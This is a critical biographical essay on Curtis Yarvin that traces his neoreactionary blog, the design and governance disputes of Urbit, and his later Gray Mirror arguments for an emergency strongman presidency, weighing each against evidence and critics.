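# Curtis Yarvin: his career from Brown and Berkeley to Urbit, Unqualified Reservations and Gray Mirror

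## Studies, early software work and the blog Unqualified Reservations, 1988–2016

Curtis Yarvin (born 1973) is an American programmer and political writer. He designed Urbit, a system of personal servers, and as "Mencius Moldbug" he wrote *Unqualified Reservations*, the blog that began neoreaction, an online movement that rejects democracy and equality in favour of rule by one accountable executive. People outside that movement read him mostly because powerful figures in Washington and Silicon Valley have cited him, as Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn’t* (2025) noted. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* credits him with giving the technology industry's right wing permission rather than new ideas.

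### Brown, Berkeley and the dot-com boom

Yarvin skipped three grades and finished high school in Maryland in 1988. Tablet magazine reports that he started college at 15 through a Johns Hopkins programme for mathematically gifted children and transferred to Brown University a year later, while according to other accounts, he went to Brown after a summer at Cornell. He graduated from Brown in 1992, entered the computer science doctoral programme at Berkeley, and left after about a year and a half for a job at a technology company.

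Yarvin's money came from a mobile software firm, called first Libris, then Unwired Planet and finally Phone.com, whose software let early mobile phones reach the web. Tablet dates its founding to 1996, a couple of years after he must have left Berkeley, so he probably didn't leave for that job. He told Tablet that the dot-com crash left him with "a few hundred thousand dollars" and a place in San Francisco, though he is the only source for the sums. This was enough for several years of reading history and political theory, much of it in old books that Google had begun to scan. In 2002 he also started work on Urbit.

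Yarvin was a libertarian by then, as were many programmers around him. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor and blogger, had pointed him to Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard, economists of the Austrian School, who reason from first principles and distrust statistics. His next influence was Rothbard's follower Hans-Hermann Hoppe, whose *Democracy: The God That Failed* (2001) described monarchy as privately owned government and democracy as publicly owned government, and called the move from monarchy to democracy a decline. Yarvin took from James Burnham, a former Trotskyist, the claim that a small elite runs every complex society and hides this behind myths. He found a model of open contempt for democracy in the Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle.

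Yarvin dates his "red pill" moment to the 2004 presidential election. The phrase comes from the film *The Matrix*, and an early post of his helped turn it into political slang for seeing through progressive illusions. During the campaign, a group of Swift Boat veterans accused the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, of lying about his war record. Yarvin believed them and expected Kerry to drop out. When Kerry stayed in, Yarvin kept believing the charges and went on to adopt other fringe positions, on the Civil War, global warming and eventually democracy.

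### Formalism

The pen name Mencius Moldbug combines Mencius, the Confucian philosopher, with "goldbug", a believer in gold as money. Yarvin first used it to get around blocks on Reddit and Hacker News. As "Mencius" he also commented often in 2007 and 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson then shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky. It was an early meeting place for people worried about AI. Some readers found Yarvin's own blog through computing. *The Unqualified Reservations of Mencius Moldbug* (2007), a post on the link-sharing site MetaFilter, recommended the blog after its writer followed a link to Yarvin's complaints about computer science graduate schools.

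In the blog's first post, *A formalist manifesto* (April 2007), Yarvin took violence to be the central problem of politics and treated it as an engineering problem. Emptywheel's *Introduction to Yarvin's Formalism* (2025) summarises the solutions he rejects. He argues that pacifism does not stop violence. He also rejects social justice, which he takes to mean equal shares of limited goods, because he says nobody knows how to equalise things, the equality would not last, and the process would have to start by taking from some people to give to others.

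His own solution assumes that violence requires both a conflict and uncertainty about who would win it. He thinks conflict over scarce things will never end, but the uncertainty can if everyone knows in advance who owns what. The formalist therefore gives legal title to whoever controls a thing now, regardless of who deserves it. Yarvin describes the United States as a badly run corporation that no one visibly controls. Applying formalism to it would mean having to "figure out who has actual power in the US", as Emptywheel quotes him, and issuing shares in proportion to that power. The new owners may then do as they like with the company, including liquidate it.

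This plan for peace has a flaw, because power shifts. A general with few shares and many tanks has as much reason to fight after the shares are issued as before, unless something can enforce the owners' rights against his tanks. Yarvin saw the problem, and much of his later design is an attempt to solve it.

### The Cathedral

A formalist first has to identify who holds power, and Yarvin did not think it was the elected politicians. In the manifesto, as VoegelinView quotes it, he complained that nearly all writers, thinkers and "smart people in general" had been progressives for at least a century. By 2008 he was calling the institutions he held responsible, the universities and the mainstream press, the Cathedral.

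The fullest statement is in *An Open Letter to Open-Minded Progressives*, a book-length series of posts that The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* calls the centrepiece of the neoreactionary canon. The ninth instalment, *OL9* (Moldbug, 2008), begins with a 1924 textbook addendum in which the historian Carlton Hayes described American Protestants as split between "Modernists", who cared less and less about doctrine, and "Fundamentalists". Yarvin sees this as the ancestor of the split between Democratic and Republican America. He argues that the Modernists dropped God and became today's progressives, so the country has an established religion that escapes the constitutional ban only because it has no god. He asks the reader to imagine the same country with Harvard and Yale as fundamentalist seminaries and every influential progressive replaced by a fundamentalist. A progressive would call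 that a theocracy, he says, and by the same reasoning the real United States is a "progressive atheocracy".

Yarvin's idea of the Cathedral differs from an ordinary conspiracy theory in that nobody runs it. The institutions that make it up have no common headquarters, yet in a line that Tablet quotes they "behave in many ways as if they were a single organizational structure". Yarvin thinks elections decide very little, because these institutions shape what voters believe and a permanent civil service carries out the policy.

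The genealogy may well be right in outline, but a belief can descend from Protestantism and still be true. Yarvin concedes as much about atheism when he says that being right about gods does not make anyone right about anything else. Harvard and *The New York Times* may also agree because they are looking at the same evidence. To show that steering rather than evidence explains their agreement, Yarvin needs a case in which the institutions agree, are wrong, and cannot correct themselves, and he chose race and intelligence.

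### Race and slavery

Moldbug based his argument on an interview that Henry Louis Gates, the Harvard scholar of African American history, conducted with James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, after Watson's disgrace over remarks on race. Gates asked Watson about two propositions, that intelligence is genetic and that the gap in test scores between Black and white people has a genetic basis. Watson's position was that "we don't know", and Gates repeated the words. Moldbug argued that if the propositions are even plausible, the Cathedral is lying, because the universities and the press teach that they are false and punish doubters. He then went further than Watson, writing that there is "plenty of evidence against human neurological uniformity", that by ordinary standards of proof the answer "is already obvious", and that anyone who accepts both propositions has no further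 need of Gates or his colleagues.

The argument is weaker than its tone suggests. "We don't know" does not support "obvious". Someone can also reject a genetic explanation of the gap without believing that all populations have identical brains, since a trait can be heritable within each of two groups while the difference between them comes entirely from their circumstances. Yarvin treats the strongest version of his opponents' view as the only one, so the case does not show the uncorrectable error he needed.

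Critics cite a post in which, by Tablet's summary, Yarvin argued that certain races were better suited to slavery than others. The historian Joshua Tait writes that Yarvin proposed private welfare and prison reforms that he knew resembled slavery. Yarvin has also written against laws that discriminate by race or sex. In 2016, after a second programming conference cancelled his talk, he wrote that he was "not an 'outspoken advocate for slavery,' a racist, a sexist or a fascist". His denial of racism is hard to reconcile with the 2008 text, unless racism means only hatred or legal discrimination and not a belief in inborn differences of intelligence between races.

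Yarvin distanced himself from white nationalism and anti-Semitism in posts whose titles begin "Why I am not". In *Why I am not an anti-Semite*, Moldbug (2007) mentions that his father is Jewish but does not base his argument on it. He calls the anti-Semitism of the writer Kevin MacDonald "probably the most courageous political belief anyone can hold" that year, but adds that courage does not make it right.

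### Neocameralism, worked through

Yarvin did not think anyone could reform the Cathedral. In the *Open Letter* he compares a "soft reset", which keeps the present government but cuts its ties to official opinion, with a "hard reset", which replaces the government. He says only the hard reset works. He had sketched the replacement a year earlier in *Against political freedom* (Moldbug, 2007), where he named it neocameralism, after the administrative doctrine of Frederick the Great's Prussia, and defined a state as "a business which owns a country".

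The worst governments of the twentieth century were dictatorships, which is an obvious difficulty for the post's argument. Yarvin responds by grouping fascism, communism and liberal democracy together as "demotism", because all three claim to rule in the name of the people, and putting hereditary monarchy in a separate category. On this view, a dictator is a gangster at the top of a party who must terrorise his subordinates, because no accepted rule secures his position and any of them might take it. A king or a chief executive can relax, Yarvin argues, because he holds his position by a law that everyone can follow.

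Yarvin illustrates the alternative with a company called Washcorp, which owns a country called Plainland. In a passage that the economics site Econlib reproduces, Washcorp's title comes from "stable and exclusive military control" of the territory rather than from a constitution or an election. Plainlanders pay Washcorp rent.

By the logic of formalism, the shares first go to whoever held power before, and after that they trade freely. Living in Plainland does not entitle anyone to a share. The Seasteading Institute, which promotes new settlements at sea, quotes Yarvin as saying that such a republic exists for the "exclusive benefit of its shareholders". The shareholders, with one vote per share, elect a board, which hires a chief executive and dismisses him if he does badly. No parliament or higher court has authority over him.

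In Yarvin's scheme, the executive treats residents well because they are the customers. He imagines a single tax on property, with owners declaring the value themselves on condition that anyone may buy at the declared price. To use invented figures, at a rate of 2 percent a family with a house worth $500,000 owes $10,000 a year. If they declare $700,000, they pay $4,000 too much, and if they declare $300,000, a stranger can buy the house for that amount, so they declare its true value. If all the property in Plainland is worth $1 trillion, Washcorp collects $20 billion a year. Safe streets and kept promises that raise prices by a tenth bring in another $2 billion, while arbitrary arrests drive buyers away. This gives Washcorp a real incentive to treat residents well, but only so far as their presence or their fears affect property prices, so it does not protect a poor tenant whom the neighbours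 would be glad to lose.

In Yarvin's ideal state, a resident who objects can use what Yarvin calls a comment box, and perhaps answer a customer survey. He can say and print what he likes, on the theory that a government no one can overthrow has no reason to care, but he cannot organise to change policy. Yarvin distinguishes personal freedom (to trade, to choose one's work or medicine) from political freedom, the freedom to influence government. His ideal state has no political freedom "because there is no politics". He also holds, with Hobbes, that a state must have the power to ban political organisations, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that it will tolerate anything anyone says.

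In *Patchwork* (2008) Yarvin proposed "a new operating system for the world", in which many small sovereign companies would compete for residents, whose only real power over a company would be to leave. He advised starting small because "Innovations in sovereignty are dangerous", a line highlighted in Xenogothic's *Patchwork 101* (2018). An economist at Econlib (2008) had objected that companies are well run only because competition kills off the worst of them, and that a firm with the American government's monopoly would soon be run no better than the government. Patchwork can answer that objection only while residents are free to leave. In *Reading Moldbug* (2015), Preinfarction wishes that Yarvin had said more about a danger he mentions himself, that a sovereign company might close its borders to those who want to get out. No authority above the company could forbid this. In *Checked Power*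 (2016), a sympathiser at Anomaly UK doubts that customers count as a check at all, since every government, whatever its form, has to deal with people it does not control.

### Who holds the keys to the army

The remaining check on the executive is the board, which can vote to dismiss him. But he commands the army and might refuse to leave. An ordinary company could call the police, but Plainland's police work for the executive, so the board could not rely on them to remove him.

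Yarvin's answer was to put a cryptographic lock on every government weapon, down to small arms, so that it would fire only with a valid code. In a passage that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Moldbug Sold Out*, on Astral Codex Ten, loyal units find that their weapons work and "Disloyal units will have to improvise." When a commenter at Econlib (2009) worried about ambitious generals, Yarvin replied that "technology obviates loyalty" if the weapons ultimately respond only to the shareholders. In one possible design, each of nine directors holds a key, weapons accept orders only from an executive whose authorisation five directors have signed, and the board dismisses him by signing for someone else.

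In Alexander's summary, the ruler holds the keys to the weapon locks, which protects him against mutiny but leaves the board unable to remove him. In Yarvin's 2009 comment, the shareholders hold them, as the scheme requires. Even then, soldiers can threaten the directors before they vote, and an executive who runs the armoury can have the locks removed or buy rifles without them. He can also steal from the shareholders by billing his private spending as a cost of government, which the locks do nothing to prevent. If the locks fail, Washcorp becomes a dictatorship because its shareholders can't enforce their votes. Anomaly UK likewise writes that shareholder voting in a sovereign company "absolutely requires" the weapon lock.

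### Passivism and the RAGE talk

On the blog, Yarvin told his followers that the way to reach Plainland was to do nothing, a policy he called passivism. It ruled out demonstrations, lawsuits, campaign contributions and political parties, new or old. In posts that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, he gave his reason as "Hitler prevention". He argued that a right-wing movement that fights for power by democratic means attracts people who love power and turns into fascism. Reactionaries should instead make themselves worthy and wait, while building an "Antiversity", a rival to the universities so reliably truthful that the public would slowly come to trust it over the government. Voters would eventually elect a candidate whose only promise was to hand over power and resign.

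In 2012 he presented a blunter version, speaking as Moldbug at BIL, an informal ideas conference, on how to "reboot" the American government. He offered the slogan RAGE, for "Retire All Government Employees", and told the audience that if Americans wanted to change their government they would have to "get over their dictator phobia". He also attacked what he called the mythology of the Second World War, hinting that Hitler's invasions had been acts of self-defence, and said America's "ruling communists" used political correctness to persecute racists and fascists. The slogan broadly fits the hard reset, but it is the one part of the design that a politician could adopt without the shareholders, the board or the locks, and politicians later did adopt it.

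### Hanson, Alexander and Tait

Robin Hanson, an early critic, debated Yarvin in person in January 2010 at a conference of the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank. Their subject was futarchy, Hanson's proposal that voters should choose a nation's goals and betting markets should choose the policies, by pricing how well each would serve those goals. Yarvin objected that someone who wants a policy badly enough can manipulate the market by betting enough to move the price to the level that triggers it. Hanson's usual reply is that better-informed traders can profit by betting against the manipulator, which pushes the price back. Yarvin was poorly placed to press his objection because his own plan also relied on a market price. The owners of Washcorp would use its share price to judge whether the country was well run.

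The longest reply came from Alexander, whose "Anti-Reactionary FAQ" (2013) ran to about 30,000 words and checked neoreactionary claims, such as that society is getting worse and that traditional monarchies were more stable and peaceful, against the historical record. This was the right test, because Yarvin's case rests mainly on the contrast between secure kings and insecure dictators, which is a historical claim. Alexander later regretted the effort. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* he recalls that neoreactionaries took his attention for sympathy and filled his comment section, while their enemies drew the same conclusion and harassed him for years.

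Joshua Tait's chapter in *Key Thinkers of the Radical Right* (2019) is the main scholarly treatment of Yarvin. Tait describes Yarvin's ideal as "a radical libertarian utopia with maximum freedom in all things except politics" and finds several contradictions in his views. Yarvin wants hierarchy but resents the cultural elite, describes a futuristic state in the language of kings, and is irreligious and often socially liberal (he favoured same-sex marriage and private drug use) yet furious with progressives. Some of these are not really contradictions, since a man can want a hierarchy and think the wrong people are at the top of the present one. Tait's last and more serious criticism is that Yarvin poses as a seeker of truth while admitting that he lies to his readers and burying his arguments in jokes.

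Even Moldbug's admirers caution readers about his irony. On the home page of *Unqualified Reservations*, his editors, who maintain it with his permission, warn against taking everything literally and quote his remark that Daniel Defoe "expects you to add your own salt". Nick Land, the British philosopher who named the movement the Dark Enlightenment, found him "all but unendurable" without a taste for irony. *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment*, a Hedgehog Review essay that quotes Land, lists the blog's irony and sloppiness among the reasons it found readers. Those qualities also make the blog hard to refute, because a claim that a critic disproves may turn out to have been a joke.

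### The end of the blog

Yarvin wrote less after Urbit became a company in 2013. One of his last substantial essays, "Technology, communism and the Brown Scare", dates from that year. Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction a Basilisk* points out that the essay never mentions Marx, though it argues that America is a communist country. Only five more posts followed before he retired the pen name. Some accounts end the blog in 2013 and others in 2014 because he had largely stopped posting by 2013 and was silent after 2014. He formally ended it in April 2016, during the conference disputes, announcing that *Unqualified Reservations* had "completed its mission".

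## Urbit and Tlon: design, departure and return, 2002–2025

Yarvin began Urbit in 2002, five years before he started his blog, and was still working on it in 2025. It is the only one of his large designs that anyone has built. Its owners vote in proportion to their property, and its ordinary users have little power except to leave, so it gives some evidence of how his political ideas work in practice.

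### From Nock to Arvo

Most people keep their messages, photographs and contacts on computers owned by companies such as Google and Facebook, which can read the data, change their terms or close the account. People can avoid this by running their own servers, but ordinary server software needs constant upkeep by someone who understands it. Yarvin blamed this upkeep on needless complexity and set out to replace nearly all the underlying software. In Urbit, each person has a virtual server, called a ship, that holds their data and connects directly to other people's ships. The Point compares Urbit's ambition to Bitcoin's, with digital "real estate" in place of money.

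The bottom layer is Nock, a language whose specification takes roughly 33 lines, according to 421's *Urbit*. Nock works on only one kind of data, the noun, which is either a whole number or a pair of nouns. Programs are nouns too. To run a program, Urbit pairs it with some data and reduces the pair by fixed rules until only the answer is left. In \*[42 4 0 1], the asterisk means "evaluate", 42 is the data and 4 0 1 is the program. Instruction 4 evaluates what follows it, here 0 1, and adds one. Instruction 0 fetches the part of the data at a given address, and address 1 is all of the data.

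```
*[42 4 0 1]
= 1 + *[42 0 1]
= 1 + 42
= 43
```

Nock can add one but has no instruction for subtracting. A program that needs the number before 43 has to count up from zero until adding one gives 43. Urbit avoids this delay by recognising common routines and running fast C versions instead, but only where someone has written them.

Programmers write in Hoon, a higher-level language that compiles to Nock. In *A Founder's Farewell* (2019), Yarvin argues that starting afresh made it easier to check data from strangers. A type in Hoon is a function that takes any noun and returns only nouns of that type, so a ship can check data by applying the type. Other systems need separate checking code, and he says most network break-ins exploit flaws in that code.

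Arvo, the operating system, is written in Hoon. It logs every event that reaches the ship and computes its present state by applying a fixed function to those events in order, so replaying the log always gives the same state. Yarvin's main example of the benefit is message delivery. If one computer tells another to add $10 to an account, an ordinary server may confirm the order and then crash before saving it, so the money never arrives. Or it may save the order but the confirmation gets lost, so the sender repeats the order and the account gets $20. An Urbit ship confirms a message only after permanently recording its effects, and it doesn't act on repeats, so every message takes effect exactly once.

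### Galaxies, stars and planets

The last layer, Azimuth, records who owns each identity. It runs on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Each identity is a number whose length determines its rank. The 256 galaxies have 8-bit numbers, the 65,280 stars have 16-bit numbers, and the 4,294,901,760 planets have 32-bit numbers. Galaxies issue stars, and stars issue planets. A planet is meant to be one person's permanent identity, though there are too few for everyone alive. A planet's star helps it find other ships and passes on software updates, and the planet's owner can move to a different star.

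Yarvin deliberately limited the supply of planets to deter spam. Email addresses are free, so a spammer whose address gets blocked makes another. Planets were supposed to cost enough to make replacing them ruinous. At $10 each, which Urbit's developers thought a fair long-run price, a spammer who needed 100,000 identities would pay $1 million and lose those identities as people blocked them.

In *Who Owns the Stars* (2019), the engineer Francis Tseng accepts that scarcity makes such attacks more expensive but objects to how Urbit achieves it. Designers of other peer-to-peer networks have proposed making newcomers solve a computational puzzle or relying on existing trust between people. Neither method creates what Tseng calls digital landlords, owners who can refuse someone an identity for any reason. Yarvin had been more open about the hierarchy in his early documents, where he called it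 "digital feudalism", with dukes in place of today's galaxies and himself as the prince.

### Tlon and the conference disputes

Yarvin worked on Urbit alone and at his own expense until 2013. He published the first code in January 2010, and the same year gave some galaxies to people who had solved an easy Nock puzzle. In 2013 he founded Tlon with Galen Wolfe-Pauly, a designer with an architecture degree from Cooper Union. They took the name from a Jorge Luis Borges story about a secret society that brings an imaginary world into being by describing it. Tlon raised a seed round of $1.5 million. Its early backers included PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, and Andreessen Horowitz, which together invested a reported $1.1 million.

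The network went live in November 2013 with roughly the features of Slack, the workplace chat program, but it was slow and full of bugs. Yarvin later wrote that Tlon could have fixed those faults in less than five years if it had put all its effort into them. He chose to keep redesigning because he thought Urbit had to be excellent before it could matter to anyone. The best parts of the code went through four or five rewrites. He also gave many parts meaningless names, on the theory that a meaningful name commits the programmer to one explanation too early. These names may have suited a man working alone, but they made the system hard for others to learn.

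Yarvin's political writing also made it harder for him to promote Urbit. In 2015 the programming conference Strange Loop withdrew its invitation to him to talk about Urbit, because the organiser thought his presence would overshadow the talk. LambdaConf, a functional programming conference, faced the same objections in 2016 but let him speak. Five speakers and three sponsors pulled out, citing his writing on race, intelligence and slavery, and the conference nearly collapsed. By 2024 the objections seem to have been to Yarvin more than to Urbit, since LambdaConf hosted an Urbit engineer that year with hardly any fuss, according to CoinDesk's *'Wartime CEO'*.

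### The departure of 2019

Yarvin left in January 2019, soon after Tlon moved the identity register onto Ethereum. He resigned as chief technology officer, gave up his board seat and voting shares, and handed over his personal galaxies to urbit.org, the future foundation, which Tlon still controlled. His family kept a non-voting minority stake in Tlon and a few thousand stars, locked up for long periods. This left Wolfe-Pauly in sole control of a company of about 20 people. Yarvin said that nobody had pushed him out and that others would never feel they owned the project while its founder was around.

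When he left, Yarvin admitted that Urbit's oldest and most fundamental code was also its worst, that a ship could still lose data, and that nobody should trust Urbit's security yet. But he thought the remaining work was "a matter of months, not years".

He also defended the way he had handed out the address space, all of which had once been his. On June 1, 2016, by the count in Paprocki and Mark (2021), in *Azimuth's First Contract Upgrade*, the 256 galaxies stood as follows:

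| Holder | Galaxies |
|---|---|
| Tlon | 95 |
| urbit.org | 50 |
| Tlon employees and their families (24 of them Yarvin's) | 40 |
| Outside investors in Tlon | 34 |
| 33 other people | 37 |

Some of the 33 had given money or code, and some had just been in the right place. Yarvin called the result thoroughly unfair but honest, and compared it to Manhattan, where he said residents don't worry about who owns the buildings or why. "Property is always and everywhere a kind of amnesty," he wrote, applying his formalism to address space. Tseng replied that many New Yorkers care a great deal who owns Manhattan, because owners leave flats empty as investments and lobby the state government. This is a good objection, and it is stronger for Urbit because galaxy owners get votes.

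### Boom and crisis

Urbit did well for a while without him. Tlon released a graphical interface in 2020, and in 2021 the Urbit Foundation separated from Tlon and took over the core software. The cryptocurrency boom pushed the price of a star to about $27,000 late that year. Artists and writers joined the programmers at the annual conference, although the network probably had only a few thousand active users in 2022. In an essay in the magazine Compact, a writer who attended that year's conference at the Foundation's expense recalls parties, unexplained downtime and friends who drifted off to the messaging app Signal. After the crypto market fell, Tlon cut its staff in early 2023, and many developers and start-ups left during the year.

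In August 2024 (some accounts wrongly give April), the Foundation's board dismissed Josh Lehman, its executive director since 2021. The Foundation had only months of funding left, and a star now sold for little more than $1,000, CoinDesk reported. Ted Blackman, the chief technology officer, and Liam Fitzgerald, a senior engineer, resigned from the Foundation, though Blackman said he would continue working on Urbit unpaid. William Ball, a board member, said the Foundation would keep half its staff.

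The Foundation's board brought Yarvin back to lead strategy, with no formal title. He did not rejoin Tlon, which by then mainly made products for the network. Christopher Colby, who had founded a prediction-market start-up, became interim director. Yarvin called Lehman "an excellent peacetime CEO" and said Urbit needed a wartime one.

The fall in prices had hurt the budget and also removed a deterrent to spam. A star can issue 65,535 planets, so at $1,000 a star a spammer could get identities for less than two cents each, instead of the $10 that Urbit's developers had hoped for. Other users could still block everything from that star.

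Yarvin planned to sell Urbit identities without waiting for the operating system. People would use a planet to sign in to ordinary websites without running Arvo. The board dropped Lehman's proposal for a new blockchain, and Yarvin favoured moving the identity register to Base, a cheap network run by the crypto exchange Coinbase. The new register would issue tokens that holders could exchange for planets, some at once and others after a delay of up to ten years. Tokens with longer delays should be cheaper. This would give the Foundation something to sell to investors, but they would have to value identities on Urbit while people were leaving it.

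### Moses, Neoscape and the Senate

According to Rettig's *Urbit Isn't Alright* (2025), Yarvin persuaded a16z, an old backer, to put in $4 million early in 2025 in exchange for more address space. Rettig, who works on the governance of another crypto project and owns some Urbit addresses, did not know the terms. He suspected that the firm was paying less for the technology than for Yarvin's connections, which had become more valuable with Donald Trump and J.D. Vance in office. His guess is plausible because the market for address space was inactive at the time.

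By July 2025 Yarvin was executive director, and the project had split over what to build. He wanted Moses, a private and anonymous social network for elites, which could win users quickly and so attract further investment. His opponents wanted Neoscape, which was closer to an operating system and, Rettig thought, harder to sell. Yarvin called the period Urbit's "year of four emperors". Rettig counted at least two further coups since Lehman's dismissal and expected a third.

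The dispute went to the Galactic Senate, in which each galaxy has a vote. The Senate has narrow powers over the network. It can change the rules for using the identity register, but it cannot take away anyone's planet, and users who dislike a decision can run different software and ignore it. The Senate also chooses the Foundation's board, and in 2025 it voted several times on the board's membership. The Urbit Foundation's *A New Epoch for The Forever Computer* (October 9, 2025) reports that the Senate had replaced the whole board with three new members, who were appointing another executive director in Yarvin's place. One of the three, known on the network as \~palfun-foslup, had co-written the 2021 explanation of the Senate's powers.

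The Urbit Foundation said that Yarvin was leaving to start a company that would develop applications on Urbit, but did not name the company. None of the posts listed on Urbit's blog up to May 2026 is about it. Work on Urbit itself has continued. The Foundation's developers have previewed a version that can store far more data, and \~sarlev-sarsen (2026), in *This Month in Urbit*, reported new tools for taking notes and sharing ebooks.

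### How far the politics explains the trouble

Compact argues that Urbit failed because Yarvin built it on his politics. In its account, power came with property and ordinary users had no vote, so nobody could hold the leadership to account, and the 2024 crisis showed that "only one person was really in charge". This is partly right. Yarvin has called Urbit a "transparent plutocracy", and a planet's owner who dislikes the rules can do little but leave. An early constitution envisaged chambers for stars and planets alongside the Senate, but in 2021 Paprocki and Mark still described these as possible future roles.

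In remarks that Tseng quotes, Yarvin described the internet as a set of corporate monarchies that needed "liberating republicanism", and real countries as badly run republics that needed a monarch. Tseng saw no reason beyond contrariness for prescribing opposite remedies. Despite Yarvin's stated preference for republicanism online, Urbit's owners choose its leaders in a way that is close to neocameralism.

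The essay's main figure for concentrated ownership is out of date. It reports that Tlon, its employees and the Foundation's employees held 185 of the 256 galaxies in 2019. Tseng published that number in 2019 but took it from the June 2016 allocation, and the 50 galaxies that the essay attributes to Foundation employees belonged to urbit.org itself. After August 2020, Tlon gave galaxies to employees who had none, keeping no control over their votes, and Tlon and urbit.org together no longer held a majority. By 2021, more than 100 people held galaxies.

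In June 2025, Compact published the claim that one man was really in charge. It looked reasonable then, but four months later the galaxy owners had replaced the board and Yarvin was on his way out. It is unclear whether he would have stayed if the vote had gone the other way. The owners were able to change the leadership, as Plainland's shareholders need to be able to do. But unlike Plainland, an American nonprofit is subject to courts and its director has no army, so Urbit's example can't show whether the weapon locks would work.

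The voting system also does not explain why so few people used Urbit. When he returned, Yarvin blamed the Foundation for encouraging outsiders to build on software that was not ready. "We kind of wound up pretending," he told CoinDesk. This is probably true, but in 2019 he had himself thought the software was months from ready. Lehman pointed to the funding. The Foundation sold galaxies to venture capitalists, who wanted growth, but growth depended on product companies that it did not control and that were leaving. Ben McCormick, a consultant at Kinode, one of those companies, said it had concluded that the software "was just not going to deliver". Kinode then built a similar network with ordinary programming tools. McCormick has a rival product to promote, but his company did leave, and his complaint was about the software rather than the Senate.

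Rettig gives the most persuasive explanation, which is that after more than twenty years Urbit was still slow and hard to build on, and had produced nothing that outsiders would pay for. He had seen other crypto projects, without Yarvin's politics, spend years on elaborate voting systems before they had a product. If such different projects fail in the same way, Yarvin's theory of government is unlikely to be the main cause of Urbit's troubles.

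His theory did shape how Urbit funded itself, by selling property in a network that hardly anyone used yet. Urbit's closest equivalent to Washcorp's share price was the price of a star, which was a poor measure of how well the project was run. The price soared with the rest of the crypto market in 2021, although the system was barely usable, and had fallen by about 96 percent by the time the board dismissed Lehman.

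## Gray Mirror: what he has argued since 2020

Yarvin returned to political writing, this time under his own name, with a Substack newsletter. Emptywheel's *Introduction To Series On Curtis Yarvin* dates its start to May 2020. The full title, *Gray Mirror of the Nihilist Prince*, recalls the "mirrors for princes", old books of advice for rulers. According to Emptywheel's *The Beginnings of Curtis Yarvin* (2025), his first post described the newsletter as a place to draft a book, a public policy manual for the leader of whatever regime replaces the present one.

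Passage Press, a far-right publisher, has since printed the first of four planned volumes of *Gray Mirror* and the first of three volumes collecting the old blog. In June 2025 the newsletter ranked third among Substack's history publications. The pastor Douglas Wilson chose the printed *Gray Mirror* as his book of the month for March 2026. Wilson often agreed with Yarvin about how power works in America but not with the underlying nihilism, because "gray too easily fades to black".

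### Power per vote

Yarvin's passivism was to end with the election of a candidate who would hand over power and resign. In his newer plan, the winner keeps power. He described it in a recorded conversation in May 2021 with Michael Anton, a national security official in Donald Trump's first administration who later joined the second. A candidate would tell voters that he meant to take full control of the government, win on that promise, and declare a state of emergency at his inauguration.

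Yarvin set out the reasoning in Gray Mirror's *The frivolity of the pundit right*, probably written the same year. He starts from the political writer Richard Hanania's explanation that American institutions lean left because liberals care more about politics than conservatives do. Most conservatives vote and then go back to their families and hobbies. Yarvin thinks it is useless for conservative pundits to try to rouse them with new issues. He had held a similar view since the Kerry affair of 2004, when, according to Vox's *Who is Curtis Yarvin, the monarchist, anti-democracy blogger*, he thought conservatives did little except complain about media bias. He proposes accepting that conservatives will never care more and getting more power out of each vote.

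Yarvin argues that votes lose power in two ways. "Interference" happens when voters on the same side elect hundreds of unconnected politicians who work against each other. "Impedance" happens when voters attach conditions, by supporting a list of policies instead of giving a leader their full consent. His cure for both is for everyone on that side to vote unconditionally for "one strongman". In his scenario, the new president announces the emergency on the inaugural podium and "declares himself the Living Constitution", and the voters go home. In *Reactionary Bricolage*, an article in *Theory, Culture & Society*, Rosenberg (2026) identifies Yarvin's novelty as this blend of anti-democratic theory with a computational view of society.

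Scott Alexander, who had written the long reply to neoreaction in 2013, had already published an objection to plans of this kind in an essay about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. He argued that educated elites rise to the top of the press, the universities and the arts in any free society, so a government that opposes elites will end up crushing all three. Yarvin quotes the argument and answers "Yes." He would close the institutions and leave the people in them unharmed. Art schools and newspapers would get "a letter from the bank", and a cap on private wealth, perhaps at $20 million, would remove the rich patrons. Ambitious people would then serve the new regime to get ahead. Yarvin says Erdoğan can't do this because the institutions that ambitious Turks care about are in New York and elsewhere abroad, whereas an American president would have them within reach.

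Yarvin cites as his precedent the Allied occupation of Germany after 1945, which closed the Nazi press and licensed a new one. But the Allies had first destroyed the German state and had troops in every city. An American president would depend on police, soldiers and bank staff to carry out orders that courts would be telling them to ignore. Yarvin answers that nobody else would have such a mandate from the voters, so nobody could resist. But presidents usually win about half the vote, and the members of Congress who opposed the president would have won elections too.

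### Roosevelt's first inaugural address

Yarvin's American example of one man taking charge in this way is Franklin Roosevelt. In a *New York Times* interview published in January 2025, part of which a commenter at Astral Codex Ten reproduces, he said that Washington, Lincoln and Roosevelt were "basically national C.E.O.s". He also said that Roosevelt's first inaugural address amounted to telling Congress to "give me absolute power, or I'll take it anyway", and that Roosevelt then took it.

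Roosevelt gave the speech on March 4, 1933, with thousands of banks closed and about a quarter of the workforce unemployed. He said he would recommend measures to Congress and seek to have them, or whatever Congress devised instead, adopted "within my constitutional authority". He hoped the normal balance between president and Congress would be enough but warned that the crisis might call for a "temporary departure" from it. If Congress adopted neither his measures nor its own and the emergency continued, he would ask it for "the one remaining instrument to meet the crisis", which was "broad Executive power to wage a war against the emergency", as great as he would have in a foreign invasion.

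Yarvin is right that Roosevelt raised the possibility of extraordinary power at his inauguration, and that he meant the passage to pressure Congress. But Roosevelt said only that he would ask Congress for that power, and nothing in the speech corresponds to the second half of Yarvin's paraphrase, "or I'll take it anyway".

The best evidence for Yarvin's view is that two days later Roosevelt closed every bank in the country by proclamation, relying on a 1917 wartime law that hardly fitted the case. Congress approved this afterwards in a single day. But Roosevelt never had absolute power. In 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law at the centre of his industrial policy, and in 1937 a Congress with huge Democratic majorities refused to let him add justices to the Court. Yarvin was more accurate in November 2026, when he wrote of a "completely tame Congress, like FDR's Congress".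 Roosevelt got his way when Congress passed his bills, so he is not a precedent for a president who declares himself the constitution.

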